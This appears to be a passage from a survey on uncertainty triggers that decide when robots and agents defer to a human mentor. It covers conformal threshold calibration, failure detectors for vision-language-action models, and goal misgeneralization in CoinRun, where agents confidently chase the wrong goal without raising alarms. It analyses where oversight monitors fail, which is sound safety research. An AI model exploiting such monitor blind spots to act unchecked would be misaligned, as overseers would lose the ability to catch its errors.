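Whatever the score, the trigger needs a threshold τ, and the designer usually has to choose τ without examples of failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that causing failures on purpose would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many kinds of failure to collect them all.

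Designers usually set τ at a percentile of the scores on familiar data instead. Suppose the delivery robot records 10,000 scores on trouble-free trips, and the designer sets τ at the 99th percentile, which is 0.3. On further trips of the same kind, about 1 percent of steps will cause a needless alarm. The rate of missed alarms depends on the scores in dangerous states, which the designer did not use to choose τ. If the estimator scored bare ice at 0.1 instead of 0.7, the robot would drive onto it, but the rate of needless alarms would stay the same.

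### False alarms over a long run

If each step has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a trouble-free run of 500 steps passes without an alarm with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. About 99.3 percent of such runs therefore contain at least one false alarm, and the average run contains five.

In practice, successive camera images are nearly alike, so steps are not independent and alarms come in clusters. If the score changed only once every 50 steps, a run would have ten independent chances of an alarm instead of 500, and only 9.6 percent of runs would contain an alarm. The average would still be five alarms per run. Correlation therefore helps an operator who takes over at the first alarm, but not one who has to answer every alarm separately.

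A designer who does not know the correlation can multiply the per-step rate by the number of steps to get an upper limit on the chance of any alarm. Lin and colleagues note that this is the tightest general limit available without a model of how the steps depend on each other. Under this limit, keeping needless alarms to 1 percent of 500-step runs would require a per-step rate of 1 in 50,000. Estimating such an extreme percentile takes a lot of familiar data, and more dangers go undetected at the higher threshold.

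One way to reduce needless calls is to defer only after several alarms in a row. If alarms occur independently at each step, requiring three in a row reduces the share of trouble-free runs with a needless call from 99.3 percent to about 0.05 percent. But if each alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, and the overall alarm rate is still 1 percent, about 40 percent of these runs contain an alarm and the three-in-a-row rule lowers the share with a needless call only to 34 percent. The rule also delays every useful call by two steps.

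Another fix is to add up scores over time. If the sum covers the whole run, it grows even when nothing is wrong. For example, 300 ordinary steps at 0.1 add up to 30, while 50 dangerous steps at 0.5 add up to only 25. A sum over a sliding window of the last ten steps would be 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. Römer and colleagues compared these options on robot arms and other machines. Scores from single steps flagged most successful runs, and a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms with little delay. Sums over the whole run could be more accurate but were much slower, and they detected failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

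A threshold can also vary over time. If the robot's score is normally 0.05 when it leaves the depot and 0.3 at a busy crossing, a score of 0.2 is unusually high at the depot but not at the crossing.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that it limits needless alarms over whole runs, however the steps within a run are correlated. In its simplest form it works as follows:

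1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the policy or the score.
2. Take the highest score in each run.
3. Choose α, the share of successful runs in which an alarm is tolerable.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Sort the n highest scores and set τ to the k-th smallest. If k is larger than n, no finite threshold will do.

Suppose nine successful trips have highest scores of 0.12, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.41, and α is 0.2. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so τ is the eighth score, 0.29. If a tenth successful trip is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It exceeds τ only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

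The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With ten runs and α = 0.1, the plain 90th percentile is the ninth-smallest score, which a new successful run exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this uncorrected percentile and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. No finite threshold from n runs can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1), so a 1 percent guarantee needs at least 99 runs. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of two real-world tasks and aimed for rates between 1 and 10 percent, so nearly all of their targets for those tasks were too low for an exact guarantee.

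*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use a band to set thresholds that vary over time. The designer divides the successful runs into two groups and averages the first group's scores at each step. For each run in the second group, the designer then finds the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average. A percentile of these amounts gives the band's width h, and the threshold at step t is the average at that step plus h. With h = 0.1, the threshold is 0.15 at the depot and 0.4 at the crossing.

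Using a separate percentile at each step loses the guarantee, because every step adds its own chance of a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared the options with a trigger that fires only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds.

| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, from each run's highest score | 59% | 13% |
| Average plus a band | 72% | 16% |
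| Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% |

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that a new successful run contains an alarm with probability at most α, averaged over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over new runs. With nine calibration runs and α = 0.2, the actual rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 20 percent by about 12 percentage points, and with 99 runs by about 4. The guarantee also applies to successful runs as a whole, so alarms may be far more common on one street than on another.

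It sets no limit on missed failures, as Römer and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not make an individual alarm trustworthy. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for robots that follow language instructions, states that a score outside the band indicates a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α". This reverses the probability, because α limits how often successful runs cause alarms. When failures are rare, most alarms can still be needless.

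The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to have come in any order. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that robot data tend to violate this assumption because successive measurements are correlated and because hardware, operators and surroundings change. If each run contributes only its highest score, correlation within a run is not a problem, but changes between runs still are.

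Suppose low winter sun raises every score by 0.1 without making the pavement more dangerous. Five of the nine calibration trips would then have exceeded the threshold of 0.29, so the robot would call its operator on more than half of its safe trips. The trigger is there to detect distribution shift, but distribution shift also invalidates the guarantee. The table from Römer and colleagues is consistent with this. Their target rates averaged 5.5 percent, but even the two types of threshold with a guarantee flagged 13 and 16 percent of successful runs, some of them in deliberately altered conditions.

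Robots that take on new tasks have the same problem. *SAFE* calibrated its threshold on tasks its detector had seen and tested it on unseen ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes this as standard practice, since there are no runs of an unseen task to calibrate on. The results can still be good, but the theorem does not guarantee them, so the evidence for them is experimental.

### When is the mentor worth asking?

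A calibrated threshold still takes no account of what the mentor can do. Let L_A(s) be the expected loss in state s if the agent acts, L_M(s) the expected loss if the mentor decides, and c the cost of asking. Acting costs L_A(s) and deferring costs L_M(s) + c, so the agent should defer when

L_A(s) > L_M(s) + c.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same condition to paid experts, so the agent should ask when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. Chow's rule is the special case in which declining to answer carries a fixed penalty. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.1, the agent should answer only when its top probability is at least 0.9.

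The rule can favor deferring in a low-uncertainty state over deferring in a high-uncertainty one. The table gives losses in minutes of delay, and asking adds 2 minutes.

| State | Uncertainty score | Robot's expected loss | Operator's expected loss | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, seen through the same camera | 0.9 | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Patch of ice | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 15 |
| Familiar but risky tram crossing | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
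| Dry pavement | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

The robot should call about the ice and the tram crossing but not about the fog, and no threshold on the uncertainty score can make it do that. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that deferring on low confidence is optimal if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every input. This rule can fail when the second model is a specialist, when the training labels are noisy, or when the data distribution shifts.

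To apply the full rule, a designer must also estimate the mentor's loss. Learning to defer does this by training the predictor and the deferral rule together on cases that include the expert's answers. The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats "defer" as one more class. Lin and colleagues explain that it was developed because common training losses based on confidence may not lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data. Human reliability also varies with fatigue, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) bases the decision partly on the expert's recent results.

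Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much a trigger loses by ignoring the mentor. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which language-model agents do chores. From the same point in a task, they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting, and recorded each result. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent, and the two kinds of state were mixed together across that range of scores. Recalibrating the score could not separate them, because it leaves their order unchanged.

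They then trained two otherwise identical predictors, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The average shortfall from the best option was 0.51 with the failure predictor and 0.09 with the value predictor. In a live test on 300 new tasks with a stronger language model as the mentor, a controller trained on the results of all the options handed over 35 percent of tasks and succeeded on 45 percent, while one based on failure risk handed over 48 percent and succeeded on 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

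Intervening can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a break-even point for this. If a share p of runs would fail, intervention rescues a share r of those and disrupts a share d of the others, then the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if more than 82 percent of runs failed anyway. About 89 percent did, and success rose slightly. On question answering, where far fewer runs failed, the same kind of intervention cut one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points, although the failure predictor had an overall AUROC of 0.94. These interventions undid the agent's last action or added a warning, and the same agent then carried on. A competent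 mentor who takes over should disrupt less, but a designer can measure r and d for that mentor in the same way.

### Will the alarm come in time?

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, raises an alarm when it detects ice 6 metres ahead, and its operator takes 10 seconds to respond. If the robot keeps moving, it reaches the ice after 4 seconds, before the operator can help. If it can stop and wait on the pavement, the alarm is early enough. On a road crossing, where waiting is dangerous, the alarm would have to come at least 15 metres before the ice, or before the robot leaves the kerb.

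Lin and colleagues describe deciding when to defer as an optimal stopping problem. Waiting may reveal whether the agent needs help, but it may also lead to an irreversible action. If the robot can safely inspect a dark patch for another second, it may avoid a needless call for help, but if it can only learn more by putting a wheel on the patch, it should call first.

Common measures of speed do not fully capture this. Römer and colleagues propose timestep-wise accuracy, which rewards both accuracy and speed by counting a detected failure as 1 minus the fraction of the run that has passed at the alarm. If a trigger catches 80 percent of failures, on average 30 percent of the way through, and raises no alarm in 90 percent of successful runs, its ordinary balanced accuracy is 0.85 and its timestep-wise accuracy is (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.73. But if the point of no return comes halfway through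 a run, an alarm at 60 percent still scores 0.4 even though it is too late to prevent the failure. *SAFE* offers a more direct comparison by marking when a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help.

Undetected failures can also distort the average detection time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages detection times only over correctly flagged failures, and warns that a detector can look fast by raising very few alarms. *SAFE* instead gives every undetected failure the latest possible time.

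### Comparing triggers with random asking

The test closest to actual use is to run the agent with its mentor at many thresholds. The designer plots the outcome at each threshold, such as the success rate, against the share of steps deferred. A better trigger produces better outcomes at the same share. The designer should also report the number of calls, since one call of 100 steps burdens an operator differently from 100 calls of one step.

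Deferring to a competent operator improves results even if the trigger is worthless, so the baseline should be an agent that defers equally often at random. Suppose a robot makes one decision per task and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while its operator succeeds 95 percent of the time. Deferring a random 20 percent of decisions gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67 percent. If a trigger reaches 70 percent while deferring equally often, only 3 of the 10 points gained over the robot alone come from choosing which decisions to defer.

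In longer tasks, asking at random can be a strong baseline. If an agent asks for help at a random 1 percent of steps, and one call anywhere in a 200-step stretch would save the run, it has an 87 percent chance of making that call. The chance falls to 1 percent if help is useful at only one step. The designer therefore has to test a randomly asking agent on the same tasks, with the mentor keeping control for the same length of time after each call.

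Evaluating a monitor requires measuring task outcomes, because the number of alarms doesn't show whether the interventions helped. In a test on 50 software-repair tasks, *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) compared monitors that interrupt a coding agent. One intervened 242 times and raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 22. Another intervened 284 times, turning one failure into a success and six successes into failures.

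A designer who reports a single point on the curve should also fix its threshold before seeing the test results. Zhang and colleagues tested a trigger based on failure risk in household tasks. It fell short of the best option by 0.506 on average when they set its thresholds on separate data, but by only 0.275 when they chose the thresholds and the order of actions using the test outcomes.

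## How well have uncertainty triggers worked in robots and reinforcement learning?

Most studies of uncertainty triggers in robots only measure how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones. Very few let the trigger change what the robot does. In one of the earliest that did, by Kahn and colleagues in 2017, the robot stayed in control but slowed down when its collision predictor was uncertain. Slowing down limits the damage from a collision without needing a mentor, but it does not help a robot that cannot work out where to go.

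### A trigger with an expert standing by

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let an expert take over from a partly trained policy, the novice, while it was still learning. The novice was an ensemble, and at each step it acted only if two conditions held:

- doubt: the variance of the members' actions was at most χ;
- discrepancy: the squared distance between the members' average action and the expert's action was at most τ.

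Otherwise the expert acted. The discrepancy condition can't serve as a trigger in deployment, because the agent would need the expert's action to decide whether to ask for it. The doubt condition needs only the ensemble. With both conditions, the expert has to work out an action at every step. Menda and colleagues remark that the expert has to be consulted only when doubt is low, but the expert also acts when doubt is high.

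They first compared the conditions on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to balance, using ten networks and a hand-designed expert. They set the thresholds so that each condition let the novice act in an equally large part of the state space. The doubt condition let the novice act around states the expert had already labelled, while the discrepancy condition let it act in scattered regions, including dangerous states where the novice and the expert happened to agree.

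The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with five networks as the novice and an expert trained by reinforcement learning. At any given level of novice skill, the novice and expert together scored higher under the doubt condition than under the discrepancy condition. Applying both conditions raised their joint score further, which is unsurprising because the expert then acts more often. The test did not include a comparison in which the expert took over equally often at random.

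The method treats unfamiliar states as dangerous because it assumes that experts avoid danger. Menda and colleagues concede that some tasks repeatedly force the expert close to it. If the delivery robot's operators steer past the same open cellar hatch every day, an ensemble trained on their driving will have low uncertainty beside the hatch, even though a small error there is dangerous.

### Scoring a policy that generates plans

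Many newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a plan of perhaps ten actions. The robot carries out some or all of the plan, then makes a new one. Many of these models produce a plan by refining random noise over several steps, using diffusion or the related flow matching, and give no explicit probabilities for their actions. A designer can sample several plans and measure their spread, but the plans may differ only because more than one is good, as when a robot can pass a bollard on either side.

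Three other signals come from work on smaller policies of this kind:

- Diff-DAgger, which Lee, Kang and Kuo published in 2025, uses the training loss. In training, the network learns to remove noise from recorded plans. In use, the monitor adds noise to the policy's own plan, has the network remove it, and calls an expert when the error is large.
- Sentinel, a 2024 monitor by Agia and colleagues, compares successive plans where they overlap. If the robot plans ten steps and carries out five, the last five steps of the old plan cover the same time as the first five of the new one. Its score, STAC, is the statistical distance between the two sets of sampled plans. A second part of Sentinel asks a vision-language model whether the task is progressing.
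- FAIL-Detect, the system from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared many scores with conformal thresholds. One of the two best, logpZO, estimates how probable the current observation's features are, given those from successful runs.

The training loss and the overlap of plans both measure whether the policy is consistent with itself, so they can miss a policy that is consistently wrong. A density score can catch such a policy, but only if the scene looks unfamiliar.

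### Monitoring tasks the detector has never seen

FAIL-Detect tested policies that each perform a single task. A VLA model may receive an instruction that is new to both the model and its monitor, and *SAFE* cites typical success rates of 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that predicts failure from the features in the model's last layer, without estimating epistemic uncertainty. It learns from successful and failed runs, and the designer records only whether each run failed, not when.

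The table gives the average AUROC on four combinations of model and simulator. The detectors were trained on some tasks and tested on others.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the least likely action token | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread of ten sampled plans | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Consistency of successive single plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Density of features (logpZO) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
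| Distance to the nearest features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Trained failure detector | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row covers only the two models that output actions as tokens, and the third leaves out a model that plans a single step at a time. The density and distance scores also had the advantage of using data from failed runs, because each compares an input's similarity to successful runs with its similarity to failed ones.

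On seen tasks, the trained detector did no better than the distance to the nearest stored features. It did better on unseen tasks, where the other scores that learn from earlier runs lost more accuracy. In one simulator, with a single unseen task, the accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 to 0.53, close to chance. The scores in the first three rows do not learn from earlier runs, so they do not depend on having seen the task.

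The winning detector's score may partly reflect how long runs last, because it adds up its outputs over the run. Römer and colleagues found that such sums do well mainly because failed runs last longer. A second version without the sum still reached 0.77 on unseen tasks, so summing probably explains little of the advantage. However, that version has a memory and could learn to track elapsed time.

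*SAFE* also reports tests on a real Franka arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. The summing version ranked the runs best, and the other version did about as well as the best distance score. In the example failures from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An operator could still pick the object up at that point, but could no longer prevent the failure.

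### Do epistemic signals beat simpler ones?

A failure detector has to be trained on recordings of failures, but an epistemic score should not need them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* adapts the deep ensemble to models that take too much compute to train several times from scratch. Its ensemble consists of two copies of one pre-trained model, each fine-tuned on the same data in a different random order.

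In flow matching, a network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed in which to change a noisy plan on its way to a finished one. The score, velocity-field disagreement, compares the velocities u¹ and u² that the two networks give for the same noisy plan. It rests on the identity

KL(p¹ ‖ p²) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u¹ − u²‖² ds,

where p¹ and p² are the two networks' distributions over plans, s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished plan), and E averages over the first network's noisy plans. Suppose a plan is a single number, and the networks produce bell curves of variance 1 with centers 2 apart. The integral then comes to 2 nats, exactly the KL divergence between those curves. If both networks instead split their plans evenly between the two sides of the bollard in the same way, their velocities match and the score is zero.

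The tests covered a simulated pushing task, simulated household tasks with altered layouts and camera views, and a real FR3 arm that handled bowls and a toy brick with unfamiliar objects in the background. Conformal thresholds came from 10 to 20 successful runs per task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.64, 0.79 and 0.73 in the three settings. The mean of 0.72 was 8 percentage points above logpZO, the best of four other methods.

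The improvement seems to come entirely from fewer false alarms. Velocity-field disagreement raised no alarm on 81 percent of successful runs, compared with 58 percent for logpZO. If these shares are averages over the same tests as the balanced accuracies, it flagged about 63 percent of failures and logpZO about 70 percent. That tradeoff would suit an operator with a thousand robots, but it is a poor one where a missed failure could hurt someone, such as beside a tram line.

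The score also tracked the fall in success more closely than the other measures did across five increasingly altered versions of each language instruction. On the real arm, an ensemble of two networks added 89 milliseconds to each plan, while an ensemble of four added 251 milliseconds and raised balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) avoid the second round of training. They make four copies of a trained model, add small random changes to some of the weights in each copy, and compute the variance among the plans from the original and the copies. All five models start from the same noise, so only their weights can make the plans differ. The original model still controls the robot.

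Their simulated test had 6,000 runs in 12 groups, with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. The most direct comparison is between perturbing the weights and sampling five plans from the unchanged model. Perturbing the weights gave a higher AUROC in all 12 groups, averaging 0.866 against 0.814. This is good evidence that varying the model provides information that varying the noise does not.

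This result is weaker evidence for epistemic scores in general. Römer and colleagues had proposed measuring the entropy of the hand positions in the sampled plans. Computed from the same five samples, this entropy had an average AUROC of 0.843 and beat the perturbation score in six of the 12 groups. How a designer summarizes the samples therefore matters more than half as much as whether the samples vary because of noise or weights. No method did well in every group. When objects moved in one set of tasks, the perturbation score was the best of the five methods, with an AUROC of only 0.640.

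A simple novelty score performed best in a test on a real robot arm. Lee and Har trained a model to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one. The model succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20. The researchers computed the scores afterwards from the recorded inputs.

| Score | AUROC, simulation | AUROC, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation on features | 0.736 | 0.948 |
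| Perturbed weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Distance to clusters of features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |

They suggest that novelty predicts failure better when the robot has only one, tightly constrained task. This is plausible because across many tasks, plenty of successful runs also look unfamiliar. But with 20 failures, the two highest AUROCs on the real arm each have a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so their order is uncertain.

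The size of the random changes, the method's main setting, must also be chosen carefully. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har used ten failed runs to help choose the value. Their method therefore needs no training, but tuning it still took failure data, which using an epistemic score was meant to avoid.

### When the simulator picks the wrong score

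*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) aims for a monitor that is fast enough to run during live control and needs no failure data or ensemble. The monitor raises an alarm when either of two scores passes its threshold. The first score is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features from those of the training data, computed separately for each step of the plan and always from the same starting noise. The second is similar to STAC but needs less computation, because it compares only one old plan with one new plan. For each coordinate of the robot's hand, it divides the average difference between the overlapping steps by the distance the new plan covers.

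Suppose the old plan puts the hand at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 12 and 14. The average difference is 1 centimetre and the new plan covers 4 centimetres, so the score is 0.25. If the new plan covered 40 centimetres, the same difference would give a score of 0.025. The monitor smooths the score heavily over time because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason.

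They tested two VLA models, X-VLA and π0.5, in the simulated household tasks with altered scenes and on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per model and task. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures flagged. A perfect score is 1, but the score expected by chance depends on how often the robot fails, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The real-robot columns show averages over the six tasks.

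| Score | X-VLA, simulated | X-VLA, real | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Training loss, as in Diff-DAgger | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of single plans | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Feature distance | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both of the last two combined | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

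For X-VLA, the STAC monitor ranked first in simulation but last on five of the six real tasks. For π0.5, it ranked last in simulation and second on the real robot. STAC may have been at a disadvantage, because these versions used 32 sampled plans and the original used 256. Still, a simulated ranking is clearly a poor basis for choosing a monitor for a real robot.

Seligmann and colleagues recommend combining plan consistency with feature distance because each did badly on some tasks. By these averages, though, plan consistency alone did at least as well as the combination in every column, and clearly better on real tasks with π0.5. The main reason to add feature distance is that it often gave earlier warning. It can respond as soon as the scene looks wrong, while the smoothed consistency score responds only after the plan has changed several times.

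Together, both parts add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each plan. The methods that draw many samples were too slow for live control, so the comparison tested them on recordings. Plan consistency requires a robot that replans before finishing its current plan, so it would not have worked in Lee and Har's tests, where the robot carried out every plan in full.

Neither part is likely to respond when the robot confidently stops or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction, because the features look familiar and successive plans agree.

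### From an alarm to a prevented failure

None of these tests of VLA monitors handed control to a person, and Seligmann and colleagues leave such takeovers to future work. The trigger of Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, does at least stop the robot. It makes a single decision, before the first movement:

1. Extract features from the first camera images and the instruction.
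2. Measure their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three bell curves fitted to features from successful runs.
3. Pass the distance to a small network, which chooses whether to act, think or abstain.
4. If the choice is to think, have the model describe the scene, add the description to the instruction and score the result once more. The robot then acts only if the scene now counts as familiar.

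The small network replaces a hand-set threshold. It learns from successful and failed runs, and from artificial mixtures of the two that serve as examples of when to think.

In simulation, the trigger stopped 682 of 1,440 runs, and 641 of those (94 percent) would otherwise have failed. Without the trigger, the two models failed in about 56 percent of all runs, so stopping runs at random would have been right about 56 percent of the time. Of the 758 runs that went ahead, 708 succeeded.

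Some of these decisions were easy, because one of the models succeeded in only 2 of 240 runs when object positions or the task had changed. A rule that always refused would have been almost perfect in those runs. Changed surroundings are a fairer test, since the other model, π0, succeeded in 49 of 120 such runs without the trigger. With the trigger, the robot refused 51 runs, of which 48 would have failed. That is much better than refusing whenever the surroundings look new.

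Izzo and colleagues also compared their score with two of the earlier monitors on the simulated tasks with changed scenes. Their score had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.89 for the detector from *SAFE* and 0.81 for logpZO, even though those monitors follow the run as it unfolds and the new score uses only its first moment. Many failures in this benchmark must therefore be foreseeable from the starting scene and the instruction, which may be less true for a robot that travels through a city.

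The hardware test consisted of 90 runs on a small tabletop arm, split equally among familiar tasks, familiar tasks with unfamiliar objects nearby, and tasks with new objects or ambiguous instructions.

| Tasks | Successes without the trigger | Successes with it | Runs refused | Refusals that prevented a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 11 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 15 | 11 |
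| New objects or ambiguous instructions | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 25 | 23 |

Of the trigger's 40 refusals, 34 (85 percent) were correct, compared with the 56 percent expected if it had refused runs at random. Refusing a run cannot make it succeed, so the eight additional successes must come from the thinking step or from chance variation between runs.

No one took over the 40 refused tasks. If an operator had completed 90 percent of them, total successes would have risen from 48 to 84 of 90. That calculation favors the trigger because the arm had not yet moved, so the operator would have started from an untouched scene.

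Taking over mid-run is harder. The operator may inherit a half-lifted bowl or a robot already on the ice, and the request for help may come too late, as it mostly did in Trinh and colleagues' coin game. But a trigger checked only at the start cannot respond if someone later reaches into the workspace.

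## Why do some errors raise no alarm?

The agent in Trinh and colleagues' coin game made a confident error, which is a wrong action with a low uncertainty score. In the game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level full of monsters and gaps and gets a reward only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then placed it at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

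In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even if the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. In the training levels, running right led to the coin every time, so the rewards didn't favor the goal of reaching the coin over the goal of running right.

Two further tests supported this explanation. The agent's critic, a network that estimates future reward, gave much higher values at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. An ensemble of such critics would probably show little disagreement when the coin moved.

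An agent can also ignore clear evidence of its mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When given a new partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included every penalty. A simple rule, such as deferring after two penalties in a row, would have caught this without any uncertainty estimate, but only after some losses.

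### Where the agent asked for help

Trinh and colleagues used a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. On 1,000 levels, they tested five triggers for asking, all based on the first agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of the most likely action and the entropy of the whole distribution. The agent collected more coins with each trigger than it did alone, and the differences between triggers were not significant.

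The thresholds were percentiles of the scores from the original levels. A threshold meant to flag 20 percent of steps in those levels also flagged about 20 percent in the altered levels. Overall, the scores had therefore barely changed, although the agent was now pursuing the wrong goal. It rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far wall.

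Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, an out-of-distribution detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It did only slightly better than the action-based triggers when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin covers very few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, but the resulting requests for help had no visible connection with the coin.

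An agent that asked for help at random clearly beat the five action-based triggers at the same rate of requests, and roughly matched the detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests came earlier in the level, while the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin. The detector that used the agent's features also spread its requests over the whole level, which may explain most of its success.

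*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared triggers in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Asking at random again beat more elaborate methods in several environments, and no method performed best in more than three. The altered CoinRun levels were harder but left the coin in the same place, so random asking can be a strong baseline even without goal misgeneralization.

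### What the agent's features left out

To see how much better a trigger could do, Trinh and colleagues used rewards to train two reference triggers on the altered levels to decide when to let the mentor act. One received the raw image and the other only the agent's internal features. A designer could not normally build either, because both learned from situations that were supposed to be new.

| Input to the reference trigger | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
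|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With either trigger, the agent collected far more coins than with any other trigger, and even more than the mentor did playing alone. Only the first trigger responded to the coin. The second prompted requests for help mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, so it could lead the agent to them without detecting them.

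Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the features might contain a faint trace of the coin that the second trigger failed to use. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would test this more directly. If the conclusion is right, no trigger that receives only these features can respond to a misplaced coin. This would be feature collapse, as with Li and colleagues' dogs and cats.

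### A hidden fact that familiar data cannot reveal

Richer features would not help if the training data contain no information about the missing fact. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs such a case mathematically. Applied to the delivery robot, it runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer fits the robot with tires made of one of two rubber compounds, each with probability 0.5. The compound is a hidden bit that the robot cannot observe.
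2. All the training trips take place on dry pavement, where both compounds behave identically.
3. The training data are therefore equally likely under either compound, and the odds remain even after any number of trips.
4. On ice, one compound always grips and the other always slips. The total entropy of the first step on ice is 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew the compound could predict the result with certainty, so all 0.693 nats are mutual information.
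5. A single step on ice reveals the compound and removes all the uncertainty.

In this case, a common definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual measure. The definition is the uncertainty that disappears with more training data, and the measure is mutual information. All the uncertainty here is epistemic by that measure, but more of the same data never removes any of it. Under the definition, it would therefore be aleatoric, even though one observation elsewhere eliminates it.

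One reply is that epistemic uncertainty need only be reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same. Young accepts this but points out that whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on where the data come from. He divides uncertainty into three parts: noise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only a different source of data would remove. A mentor who knows the tires is such a source for the robot and can tell it what another million dry trips would not.

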